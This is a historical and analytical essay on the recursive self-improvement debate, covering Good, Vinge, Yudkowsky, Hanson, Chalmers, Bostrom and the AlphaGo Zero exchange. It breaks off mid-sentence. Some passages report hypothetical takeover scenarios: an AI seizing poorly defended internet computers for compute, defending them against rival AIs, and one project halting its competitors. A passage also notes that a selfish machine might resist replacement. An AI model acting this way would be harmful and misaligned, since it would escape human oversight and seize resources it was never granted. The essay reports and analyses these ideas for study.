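# Recursive self-improvement in AI: from forum debate to engineering practice

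## What recursive self-improvement means and where the idea came from

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which in turn contribute more to building the next ones. The idea goes back to the first years of electronic computing, but for decades it had little engineering behind it. Mathematicians, economists and science-fiction writers argued over what would happen if a machine became good enough at designing machines. Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that by 2026 the leading AI companies were talking about having AI do more and more of the work of building its successor.

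The loop might cause an intelligence explosion, a strong acceleration of AI progress in which years of advances arrive within months or less. But self-improvement can happen without an explosion. The loop might only multiply the speed of progress by some fixed amount, or the gains might quickly fizzle out, and Ord counts both as recursive self-improvement. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. Writers call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes, and "foom" is forum slang for a very fast one. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI" for an initial AI built to understand and rewrite its own design.

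### Who does the work, and what improves

People use "recursive self-improvement" for three different arrangements. In the first, a program edits its own source code, and the edited version does the next round of editing. In the second, human researchers stay in charge and AI makes them more productive by writing some of their code, running some of their experiments, or finding a more efficient way to multiply matrices. In the third, an AI system designs its successor with no human help, and the successor doesn't have to share any code with the system that designed it.

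These do not always occur together. A program could rewrite itself many times and get better only at one narrow task. A laboratory could use AI tools to double its researchers' output, but if people still decided what to try next, progress would still have to wait for them. Ord deliberately uses the term for the whole range, from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it. This makes sense for studying the loop from its beginnings, but it also means a company can truthfully claim recursive self-improvement when its engineers have merely started to use a good coding assistant, and a reader may take the claim for something much stronger.

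It also matters what the AI improves. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, data and code while using existing chips. Ord writes total AI labour as L = C × A, where C is the computing power available for research and A is the efficiency with which AI turns computing power into work. If A doubles, the same data centre does the work of twice as many AI researchers, who can then try to raise A again. An intelligence explosion that happens this way, with a fixed stock of chips, is called a software-driven explosion.

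The chip loop is slower. AI designs a better processor, but somebody has to manufacture and install it before it can help design the next one. The factory loop, in which AI and robots build more chip plants, power stations and machines that make machines, is slower still because new factories take years. Ord calls the time one trip round a loop takes the generation time. New software can be on every machine in a data centre within minutes, so the software loop's generation time is however long the research and training take.

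Much of the early debate was about chips. The computer scientists Ray Solomonoff, in 1985, and Hans Moravec, around the turn of the century, wrote equations in which AI labour speeds up Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing performance. More recent models often hold the chips fixed and include only improvements in software. An objection to one feedback loop can therefore fail to apply to the other. For example, the years it takes to build chip plants are a good reason to expect a slow chip loop, but have little bearing on better training algorithms.

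### Good's argument of 1965

The idea had several forerunners. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline that the researcher Luke Muehlhauser wrote under his forum name (lukeprog, 2012), starts the history of the argument with the mathematician John von Neumann. In 1948 and 1949 von Neumann argued that an automaton below a certain level of complexity can only produce automata simpler than itself. Above that level it can produce more complex ones, and the process can become "explosive". In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for BBC radio, Turing (1951) expected that machine thinking, once started, would soon overtake human thinking. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1966 that programs with a genuine capacity for self-improvement would set off a rapid evolutionary process.

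Von Neumann's mechanism was reproduction and Turing's was learning. The mechanism that later writers took up, a machine doing the work of a machine designer, is the one that the British mathematician I. J. Good described. He had it by 1959, and the version that everyone quotes came six years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the claim that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. He gave most of the paper to the brain and to meaning, since he thought the designers would need to understand human thought better first, and he guessed that the machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry. The argument about the explosion takes up a few sentences:

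1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. People would therefore never need to invent anything again, so long as the first such machine was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control.

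The definition starts from the strong assumption that the machine is a far better designer than any human. Given that assumption, the claim that it could design a better machine is hard to fault. Humans designed the machine, so a much better designer should be able to improve on their work at least once.

One improvement is not an explosion, and everyone later disputed the inference from a machine that "could design even better machines" to an explosion that would "unquestionably" follow. In the 1959 version, which lukeprog quotes, the explosion would "clearly" occur. Neither version includes an argument for the inference.

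Ord points out that Good leaves the repetition implicit: the first AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and so on. But repetition alone does not guarantee an explosion. Suppose every machine designs a better one, as Good said it could, but each improvement is half as large as the one before. The gains are then 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and their total never exceeds 2, however long the series runs. For an explosion, the improvements have to stay the same size, come faster and faster, or both. Whether they would depends on how hard the next improvement is to find, which the definition of an ultraintelligent machine does not settle.

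In a 2007 analysis of self-improving AI in the philosophy journal *Minds and Machines*, J. Storrs Hall reasoned that if humans can, given enough time, build an AI that is their equal, that AI can build another at the same level. But he argued that it does not logically follow that either AI can improve itself without limit.

A smaller gap in Good's argument is that a machine able to design a successor might not do so. Good (1962) had remarked in an earlier text that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a much better one.

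None of this refutes Good, but his few sentences establish only a possibility, and any estimate of its probability needs other support. He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He also found it curious that hardly anyone outside science fiction made the point about a last invention, according to the passage reprinted in *Good 1964*, a flyingpenguin blog post on the paper's origins.

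### Vinge and the singularity

Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who also taught mathematics at San Diego State University, brought the idea to a wider public. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center helped to sponsor, Vinge (1993) predicted that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. He added that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

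His argument for the runaway is close to Good's. He expected progress to be much faster once greater-than-human intelligence drove it, and he saw no reason why that progress would not include creating still more intelligent entities on a still shorter timescale. He compared this to the difference between animals and humans. Animals adapt only as fast as natural selection can test them against the world, whereas humans can simulate the test in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations even faster would bring a change from the human past as sharp as the earlier change from animals to humans. The analogy gives a reason to expect speed, which Good had not supplied, but it rests on a single earlier case.

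Vinge called the event the Singularity, meaning a point at which existing models stop working and a new reality takes over. The term is broader than "intelligence explosion", because AI was only one of his four routes to it. The others were computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He stressed that people living before the change could not foresee what would follow it. He also described how the Singularity might fail to happen. If nobody could automate the complex design work behind each new generation of hardware, performance would level off in the early 2000s, and the world would have some very powerful machines but no runaway growth in intelligence.

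### The mailing lists and the blogs

The debate that followed took place mostly online, among people who often knew one another only by email. It began on the Extropians mailing list, which started in 1991 and served transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits. According to lukeprog, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and Yudkowsky all developed ideas there that they later published. Much of the list's early record is unavailable because subscribers had agreed to keep it private.

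*Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998) preserves part of a public debate from September 1998, in which Finney, Hanson and colleagues spent two weeks trying to pin down what Vinge had claimed. Robin Hanson, then a health policy scholar at Berkeley and later an economist at George Mason University, wanted one definite argument to examine. The closest he could find was a piece by Yudkowsky about computers speeding up chip research. Yudkowsky argued that computer speeds double every two years because human researchers make them double. If computers that match humans do the research instead, the first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that six months. The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + … add up to four years, after which, by this reasoning, computing power is infinite.

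The waiting times between doublings form the same kind of shrinking series that can cap the gains in Good's argument. This series depends on the assumption that researchers who think twice as fast will halve the time to the next doubling. Hanson attacked that assumption, writing that nobody would expect the doubling time to halve if the industry doubled the number of people in hardware research next year. Damien Sullivan, another subscriber, observed that engineers had long been using each generation of chips to design the next. He could see why such a loop would be exponential, but not why it would be explosive.

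Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the scenario to illustrate positive feedback, and that it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought rather than its speed. He thought that with computing power equal to one human brain and an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could produce an intelligence of superhuman scientific ability within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. In another post, he wrote a parody of the King James Bible in which the Singularity revealed itself to the mathematician, the nanotechnologist, the economist and the "cognitive engineer" (himself), and each described it in the terms of his own trade. The parody is a fairly accurate account of who took part in the discussion and why they kept talking past one another.

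Yudkowsky explained more clearly what he meant by quality of thought in his writing on seed AI. In a list post from about 1999, he defined a seed AI as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. It would redesign itself to be more intelligent, then use that intelligence to redesign itself again, until it reached the limits of its hardware or became clever enough to build new infrastructure quickly. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a long treatise on how to make such a system benevolent, has a section on the idea. Ord traces the phrase "recursive self-improvement" to Yudkowsky's writing of that year.

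Good's machine is far more intelligent than any human from the start, whereas a seed AI, as LessWrong's *Seed AI* describes it, may start with minimal intelligence and surpass human intelligence by rewriting itself many times. It also combines two of the meanings of self-improvement, since the program edits its own code and does so without human help. For years afterwards, many people who heard the term pictured a single program working alone on its own source code.

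The argument moved from mailing lists to blogs. Hanson and Yudkowsky both wrote for Overcoming Bias, a blog on human error and rationality that began in 2006, and they held their long debate there in 2008. The debate later appeared as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In 2009 Yudkowsky's essays became the initial content of LessWrong, a community site where anyone could post and readers voted on what they read. Its readers included programmers, students, philosophers, economists and many amateurs.

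Very little of this discussion appeared in machine learning journals or conferences. Turing had spoken on the radio, and Vinge's essay reached general readers through the magazine *Whole Earth Review*. Yudkowsky's own institute published his 2001 treatise, and he wrote *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) for an edited book. Solomonoff's equations appeared in a management journal. An exception came half a century after Good, when a journal of experimental and theoretical AI published *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of the types of self-improving software and their limits. The forums let people develop a strange idea at length without a referee's approval, and they kept a record of who had said what. But hardly anyone there had a system to test, so participants argued by analogy with evolution,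 economic history and the chip industry, and had no experiment to point to when they found the other side's analogy unconvincing.

In 1998 Vinge had sorted the possibilities for the list into a hard takeoff, a soft takeoff and no singularity. His first bet was a very hard takeoff spread across a fine-grained network of machines, and his second was that software would prove too complex to manage and there would be no singularity. Few took up the first combination, and people soon treated the speed of the change and the number of projects sharing in it as a single question. Yudkowsky and those who sided with him expected a sudden explosion inside one project, whose AI would outpace everyone else before they could react. Hanson and others expected a gradual acceleration across many projects, each borrowing from the rest. A third group expected no runaway, because each improvement would make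 the next one harder to find or because something other than intelligence would limit the rate of progress.

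## The case for a sudden explosion inside one project

Good's few sentences covered only an AI repeatedly improving on its own design. Yudkowsky's view of a sudden explosion inside one project also requires that the improvements come in quick succession and that rivals be unable to catch up.

### Chalmers's premises

The most careful statement of that part came from outside the forums. David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, took up the question after an invitation to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguished three levels of machine. What he called AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

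1. AI will exist before long, absent defeaters.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a ban.

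For the first premise, Chalmers argued that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate. He added that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers with foresight should manage it much faster. The second premise depends on how people get to AI. Programmers can nearly always improve a program or a learning algorithm once it works, so an AI built by programming or machine learning would soon have a better successor. Simulating a brain more accurately would not make it more intelligent, but Chalmers thought brain simulations would still help researchers find a method they could extend.

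The explosion comes from the third premise, which Chalmers supported with a version of Good's argument written as a mathematical induction. The first AI+, AI₁, is more intelligent than its creator, AI₀, by some factor, so it can design a system better by the same factor than anything AI₀ could design. That system, AI₂, can then design AI₃, and so on. Every step relies on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations. If the gain starts at 10% but halves with each generation, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

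Chalmers thought an opponent's best chance was to deny this thesis. In its defence, he pointed out that small differences in design ability among humans seem to make large differences to what they design. His example was Turing, who helped to create the computer, while an average person would have produced nothing of importance. But the thesis requires a good designer to build a better designer, and the example shows only a good designer building something useful.

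Chalmers also showed that the argument needs only part of the thesis. The thesis can fail for most systems as long as it holds for one kind, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. "Intelligence" also doesn't have to be a single quantity. Programming ability would be enough if good programs write better programs and other important abilities improve along with it. A harder problem is that there is no agreed scale for measuring these gains. Steady 10% gains on one scale become shrinking percentage gains on a logarithmic version of it, so the thesis can be true on one scale and false on the other. Chalmers answered that the scale has to match our intuitive sense of how far apart two minds are, which is reasonable but not something anyone can measure.

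The journal that published the article gathered 26 responses. Chalmers answered them in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), and he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had concentrated on the proportionality thesis. He concluded only that there was a prima facie case that several cognitive abilities would explode, and he thought the most likely obstacle was that people or machines would choose not to continue. He thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

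These premises don't require the explosion to be sudden or to happen in one place. They are also consistent with improvement that takes decades or is spread across a thousand laboratories.

### Folding the curve in on itself

Yudkowsky had already argued that self-improvement would be fast in his 2008 blog debate with Hanson. *Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) uses bonds as an example. An investor who pockets the interest gains a fixed amount each year (y = m × t), while one who buys more bonds with it gets exponential growth (dy/dt = m × y). At 5% a year, $100 becomes $350 after fifty years for an investor who keeps the interest as cash and about $1,150 for one who reinvests it.

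For thousands of years, humans have used their knowledge to produce more knowledge, but their brains have stayed roughly the same. An AI that rewrote its own cognitive algorithms would be improving the system that produces the knowledge. Yudkowsky called this folding the curve in on itself. He expected the improvements either to peter out quickly or to "go FOOM", meaning accelerate explosively. He thought a gradual takeoff was unlikely because it would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate.

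One reader objected in the comments that m in the equation can take any value, so the equation allows slow growth as easily as fast growth and has no special dividing line between them. Another asked how Yudkowsky could refuse to predict the trajectory and still call a gradual one unlikely. Yudkowsky compared the problem to predicting the path of the asteroid Apophis. An astronomer may not know exactly where it will go, but can still work out that it would have to pass through a small "keyhole" in space to hit Earth. Yudkowsky thought the speeds that seem normal to humans were a similarly small part of the range of possible speeds.

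This is a good reply if every speed is about equally likely to begin with. But a commenter answered that humans would do all the work of improving the AI, possibly for many years, until it became very intelligent, and that it would depend on the human economy for some time afterwards. On that view, the process would begin at human speed, whatever happened later.

Apart from recursion, one of Yudkowsky's reasons to expect a jump was that an AI might suddenly gain far more computing power. In his example, an AI runs on a thousand processors and improves so slowly that it would need fifty years to make the changes it has already planned. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents a large number legally, and has 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if this only makes it ten times faster at improving itself, those changes would take five years. Each improvement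 also runs on 10,000 times as much hardware, so it does more to speed up the next one.

He also thought existing hardware might be more than enough. Processors in 2008 ran about two billion steps a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second. He suspected a midsize computer cluster with the right program could think much faster than a human, even with less total computing power than a brain. If so, whoever found the right program would already have the machines to run it.

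Yudkowsky expected the last jump, the "real FOOM", to come with insight, when an AI could do AI theory well enough to rewrite the field's standard textbook as well as its own source code. He said this timing was a guess. He also doubted that any mathematics could predict the course of a hard takeoff, because feedback would amplify even small irregularities.

### The nuclear pile

Five years later, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to turn the argument into a research problem in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, published by his own institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He asked about the returns on cognitive reinvestment. If an AI uses its thinking to develop better algorithms, faster processors or a larger "brain", how much more thinking can it then do, and can it keep reinvesting the gain?

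He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built in a Chicago rackets court. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The number k is how many new neutrons each neutron leads to on average. With k = 0.9, a hundred neutrons lead to 90, then 81, then 73, and the reaction dies out. With k = 1.1, they lead to 110, then 121, then 133, and the reaction grows until something stops it. Adding bricks raises k because a neutron then passes more atoms before it escapes. The last bricks are the same as the others, but they raise k above 1.

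The speed of the reaction also depends on how long each round takes. On 2 December 1942, Fermi's pile reached k = 1.0006 and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. Doubling took that long only because about 0.6% of the neutrons come out late, when fission products decay. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same k, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Yudkowsky used the pile to separate three possibilities for AI:

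- **Fizzle:** k is below 1. Each gain in intelligence pays for a smaller one, and AI never amounts to much.
- **Combustion:** k is slightly above 1. AI adds to economic growth over a long period, much as other technologies have. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
- **Explosion:** k is well above 1, and the gains are prompt.

Prompt gains are those an AI can make without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory, such as by rewriting code or renting existing computers. He argued that an AI would naturally prefer them. An investment that multiplies an AI's resources by 1.001 every hour grows them more than 6,000-fold in a year if the AI can keep reinvesting, which is far more than an investment that multiplies them by 100 over the same year.

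Yudkowsky stressed that he meant the pile as an illustration, not as an argument by analogy. He was right to, because Fermi had calculated beforehand that his pile would go critical between its 56th and 57th layers of bricks, and nobody could do an equivalent calculation for an AI. Yudkowsky therefore needed other evidence that k would be large.

### What he took from human evolution

His main evidence was the evolution of humans from ape-like ancestors. Natural selection makes small random changes and keeps what works, without foresight. Yet the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans didn't take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus*, an earlier ancestor, to *Homo erectus*. He reasoned that if intelligence became drastically harder to improve at each step, the fossil record would show the later step taking much longer.

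The hardware did not grow enormously either. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but humans can do vastly more. Yudkowsky thought better algorithms accounted for most of this difference. If so, human evolution is evidence against the claim that each further step in intelligence always requires exponentially more computing power. *Hard Takeoff* contrasts a roughly fivefold increase in brain size over five million years with an AI that expands onto 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes.

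The 2013 paper also argues from the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the human body's total. When a mutation makes the brain more efficient, natural selection can favor a smaller brain that uses less energy or a bigger one that does more. Because human ancestors' brains grew, Yudkowsky inferred that better algorithms had raised the value of extra brain tissue, just as more efficient lamps can lead people to use so much more light that they spend more on it in total. Similarly, better code could make additional hardware more valuable to an AI, which would make further improvements to the code more valuable.

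Natural selection also applied fairly constant pressure to these brains from outside. *Homo erectus* did not use its intelligence to choose its next mutations, whereas an AI would use every gain to search for the next one. Yudkowsky concluded that a self-improving mind should either get stuck at an early stage or enter a fast explosion, with only a narrow border between these outcomes.

He qualified nearly every step of this argument. He called his summary of the fossil record incredibly oversimplified and admitted that we can learn very little about the size of the returns from brain sizes. In 2008 he had written that the gap between chimpanzees and humans only "lightly suggests" a critical threshold. These qualifications are fair, because evolution left only one example of a species reaching human intelligence, and we can't tell from it how much was due to better brains and how much to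 the one-time benefit of being able to pass on knowledge. The evidence counts against a sharp increase in difficulty just below the human level, but we can infer much less from it about how quickly engineers, or an AI doing their job, could improve a machine above that level.

### Bostrom's formula

Nick Bostrom condensed the question into a formula in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which brought the argument to many people who had never visited the forums:

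rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort going into a system. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further unit of intelligence requires. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. Bostrom's crossover is the point after which the system supplies most of it.

Suppose a system past the crossover has an intelligence of 90 points and puts in one unit of effort a month for every point. Its developers put in another 10 units. That makes 100 units a month, 90% of it from the system. If each additional point costs 10 units, the system gains 10 points in the first month, where the developers alone would have managed one. What happens next depends on recalcitrance:

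- If it stays at 10, total effort doubles about every 6.9 months. Growth is exponential.
- If it halves each time total effort doubles, the doublings take 5 months, then 2.5, then 1.25. Growth runs away within ten months, as in Yudkowsky's example of computers doing chip research.
- If it doubles each time total effort doubles, the doublings take 10 months, then 20, then 40. Growth is linear, and the system never takes off.

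The system does at least 90% of the work of improving itself in all of these cases, so doing most of that work need not lead to an explosion. Even in the exponential case, people have years to react unless recalcitrance starts very low.

Bostrom gave several reasons why recalcitrance might be low near the human level. Unused computing power might be available, and a system that had learned to read could absorb a library of knowledge very quickly. If programmers were stuck because they lacked one idea, the system might jump from below human level to far above it when somebody found that idea. He thought a takeoff lasting decades was less likely than one lasting between minutes and a few years, but he did not claim that a takeoff was near. None of these reasons is a measurement of recalcitrance, so somebody who expects a slow takeoff can accept the same formula and use a higher value.

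### Why nobody would catch up

Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting one winner mostly followed from his reasons for expecting a fast explosion, though a fast explosion could still happen in many places at once. A seven-day lead hardly matters if AI capabilities double once a year, but a project that goes from human level to superintelligence within those seven days can stop the runner-up before it gets started. Bostrom likewise thought that two projects were unlikely to go through a takeoff at the same time if it lasted only hours, days or weeks.

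Yudkowsky thought a single winner was more likely if few projects were competing, they kept their research secret, their designs differed so much that one AI's improvements were useless to another, and the crucial improvement was an algorithm that only the leader had. He compared this to chimpanzees, who never caught up with our ancestors because genetic improvements did not pass between the two species, whereas countries catch up by copying one another's technology. In a comment on the 2008 debate, reprinted by Hanson and Yudkowsky, he added that an AI that seized the internet's poorly defended computers could then defend them against other AIs.

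Compounding self-improvement alone is not enough to cause a sudden explosion inside one project. According to *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, an essay hosted on gwern.net, self-improvement must also be the fastest available route to progress. A project that improves itself by 10% a month will fall behind if everyone else gains 20% a month by sharing their discoveries.

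Yudkowsky accepted part of this point. Chess programs had improved faster once programmers shared their source code, and Hanson had argued that AI designs would become more alike. Yudkowsky wrote that this had moved him towards thinking that an explosion spread across many projects was "not completely unthinkable". He still leaned towards a single winner because he expected returns large enough to outweigh everything else.

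### What these texts led people to expect

The authors rarely made dated forecasts, and the popular version of the argument is often more definite than the originals. Yudkowsky came closest to a forecast near the end of the 2008 debate, when he wrote that he expected a fast, local jump in capability over weeks or hours rather than years or decades. The table lists the main expectations and their qualifications.

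| Expectation | Basis in the texts | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| The AI rewrites its own source code | The central mechanism of *Hard Takeoff* | Yudkowsky also allowed for a "soup" of self-modifying programs, or for somebody spending an unprecedented amount on computing power |
| Modest hardware is enough | A midsize cluster might out-think a human | He presented this as a suspicion, and expected the AI to acquire more hardware later |
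| The explosion takes days or weeks | His 2008 statement about weeks or hours | In 2013 he allowed for anything from seconds to years before superintelligence |
| A small team sets it off | An unshared algorithm matters more than size | His 2013 list of possible builders included Google and governments |
| One project wins decisively | A short lead becomes an unbeatable one | The outcome might depend on policy, and sharing could prevent it |
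| There is little middle ground | An AI either gets stuck or breaks through | Humans might have to do most of the work until the AI could do computer science at their level |

The idea that the project would be a small team is the least supported part of the scenario. Yudkowsky's argument requires only that one project be ahead, whatever its size. His institute's hope of building a seed AI itself probably did more to create the impression of a small team than his arguments did.

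Yudkowsky thought Good had assumed far too much by starting from a machine that surpasses humans at everything. He guessed that an explosion would need much more than a program that tunes other programs, but significantly less than many fast-running copies of an AI equal to John von Neumann. He also took seriously the idea that an AI would contribute little until it could compete with human computer scientists. In that case, a long period in which people and AI systems improve AI together would fit his account quite well, though it wouldn't resemble the scenario that made the account famous.

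### Soares on what the argument was for

By the 2020s, the leading AI systems were large neural networks whose abilities came from training, and people had begun to ask why MIRI had spent so long on programs that rewrite their own code. Nate Soares of MIRI replied in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022), which his colleague Rob Bensinger wrote up from Soares's outline. They argued that critics had forgotten which views MIRI had been answering. Around 2008, most people who discussed advanced AI at all held that it was impossible, that it would not get far beyond human level, or that it would be good by nature.

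Recursive self-improvement was an answer to the claim that AI progress would stall at human level. If an AI can do AI research, there is no obvious reason for progress to stop when it equals its makers. MIRI answered a separate claim, that AI would be good by nature, with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. According to Soares, the important conclusion was that sufficiently capable AI would rapidly leave humans far behind, and whether it got there as a seed AI was secondary.

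Soares conceded that Yudkowsky had been wrong in his best guess before deep learning, which was that powerful AI would be a small, clean, well-understood program. Researchers had instead built powerful systems with brute-force methods, without understanding intelligence much better. Soares also conceded that MIRI's staff had been slow to see how far deep learning might go. In January 2015, he gave it a 10–40% chance of leading all the way to general AI. He also accepted that AI might become extremely dangerous before it did much to improve itself.

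Even so, he thought events had proved the argument right. His example was AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself and soon far surpassed human players. AlphaZero is good evidence that human ability is not a natural stopping point, at least in board games. But DeepMind wrote the learning algorithm and AlphaZero never redesigned it, so its success is not evidence that an AI would improve its own design within days, or that one project would get far ahead of all the others.

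A commenter on the essay also disputed the history. The Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, had intended to build a seed AI, and in a 2011 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky jokingly called it the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions". Soares had acknowledged that seed AI was once Yudkowsky's top guess, so the disagreement is about emphasis. But the institute did more than use the idea to argue that AI could surpass humans. By planning to build a seed AI, it was betting on a particular way for that to happen, and this bet can be judged separately from the broader conclusion.

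## The case for gradual acceleration across many projects

Robin Hanson agreed that AI would help improve AI, and that an economy run by AI could grow much faster than today's. He expected the acceleration to start with emulations, computer copies of individual human brains, and less human-like AI to follow within a few years. But he disputed that one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks about as broad as the world economy.

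### UberTool and the debate of 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on Overcoming Bias in late 2008. Their book reprints 55 posts from the debate, three of them by guests Carl Shulman and James Miller.

Hanson opened on 12 November with an imaginary company. Tools help make other tools. For example, a lathe can help make a better drill, which can help make a better lathe. When such a cycle is short and each tool helps the next one a lot, the set can improve very quickly for a while. Hanson thought these bursts of mutual improvement usually ended soon, and he counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

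The company, UberTool, tells a venture capitalist that it has found an exceptionally good set of such tools. It plans to sell a few minor patents but keep its main improvements secret, using them to make its own toolmakers more productive until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince the investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. Yudkowsky answered that the invention would have to be on the scale of animal brains, human brains, farming or industry, then added that farming was too low a standard.

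The next day, Hanson offered a real case. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build a set of rapidly improving tools, and then led a skilled team that tried to build them. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He had understood the most powerful invention of his century earlier and in more detail than almost anyone else. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Their tools did not seem to have made them radically productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson asked why anyone who found UberTool implausible should believe that a small team of AI minds would do better.

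Engelbart never claimed that his team would take over anything, and we can't infer from one underfunded project how strong every such loop will be. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop lacked "recursivity", by which he meant how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to that same competitor. A mouse might save a programmer some time, but it doesn't improve the programmer's brain.

Hanson wrote that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity, and that he didn't see why AIs would build up advantages faster than human tool teams. Yudkowsky thought an AI improving its own thinking was a new kind of process, while Hanson saw it as another set of tools improving one another. They debated again in person in 2011 but never resolved the disagreement. Hanson returned to the subject in 2014 with *I Still Don't Get Foom*, a response to Bostrom's book.

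### Why Hanson expected nobody to pull away

Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had travelled forward in time to see modern software. To be effective, most tools need thousands of small improvements as well as a few key insights, and those improvements usually come from a large community of builders and users. Hanson likewise thought that an AI system's usefulness would come mostly from accumulated knowledge and specialised parts, and much less from its architecture, meaning the basic design of the mind.

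Yudkowsky's best counterexample was the difference between humans and chimpanzees, which he thought reflected an important improvement in architecture. Hanson answered that this improvement might have been a one-time gain, because it let humans start accumulating culture. But a chimpanzee raised among humans doesn't learn physics, so people need a suitable brain to use what others have learned. Even if Hanson is right about why humans succeeded, a better architecture might let an AI absorb the same culture much faster.

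The number of insights affects how far ahead a leader can get. Hanson listed fifteen factors that influence how much better the best firm in a market is than its competitors, including how "lumpy" the design is. A firm can win by a wide margin if success depends on a few crucial choices and it gets them right. A wide margin is less likely when success depends on thousands of small choices, because every firm gets some right and some wrong.

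Suppose, for example, that each design choice adds 1 point to a product's quality on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and that the choices are independent. With 4 choices, the average product scores 4 and the standard deviation is 2, so a firm two standard deviations above average has a product twice as good as the average one. With 10,000 choices, the average is 10,000 and the standard deviation is only 100, so a firm two standard deviations above average has a product 2% better than the average one.

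However, the choices may not be independent. If a firm has an AI that makes each of its 10,000 choices 10% better than average, the gains add up instead of cancelling out, and its product is 10% better than average. If the firm can use that product to improve its next 10,000 choices, its lead can grow. Small insights therefore protect against a runaway leader only if no single advantage helps with most of them.

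Hanson also expected innovations to leak. Competitors copy what they can see, and copying is easier when firms use the same standards. Firms also buy from one another, so when one firm does well, its suppliers share the gain. Yudkowsky agreed that every factor on Hanson's list was relevant and added some of his own, including whether competitors share values. He thought rival AI projects with different values were less likely to cooperate than Engelbart was to share the mouse with fellow scientists.

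Hanson thought history supported his view. Earlier transitions had been very unequal; for example, our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other on Earth. But when farming and later industry arrived, the benefits spread across many groups. He attributed this mainly to information leaking much more easily, partly because people shared more standards. If that trend continued, the benefits of the next transition should be shared too.

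This is a better argument than saying that past growth was gradual, because it includes a mechanism. But the mechanism depends on how quickly rivals can copy the leader. If the leader's abilities double every year and everyone else copies them after six months, the leader is never more than about 41% ahead. If its abilities double every month, the same delay makes them 64 times those of its rivals. Leaks that were fast enough to spread the steam engine might be far too slow for an AI that improves within weeks, so Hanson's case for many winners depends partly on his view that no single system would improve that fast.

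### The exchange over AlphaGo Zero

For nine years, the two men had no AI system that both could treat as evidence. In October 2017, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind published details of AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Goodhill (2017) reported that after three days of training, it beat an earlier AlphaGo 100 games to none while using less computing power.

The earlier AlphaGo learned partly from human experts' games. It searched through possible continuations using one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network and learned without human games. It played against itself, searching ahead at each move to find a better one than the network first suggested. Training then brought the network's suggestions closer to the search results, and the improved network made the next search stronger.

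Yudkowsky, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted this as evidence for his side for three reasons:

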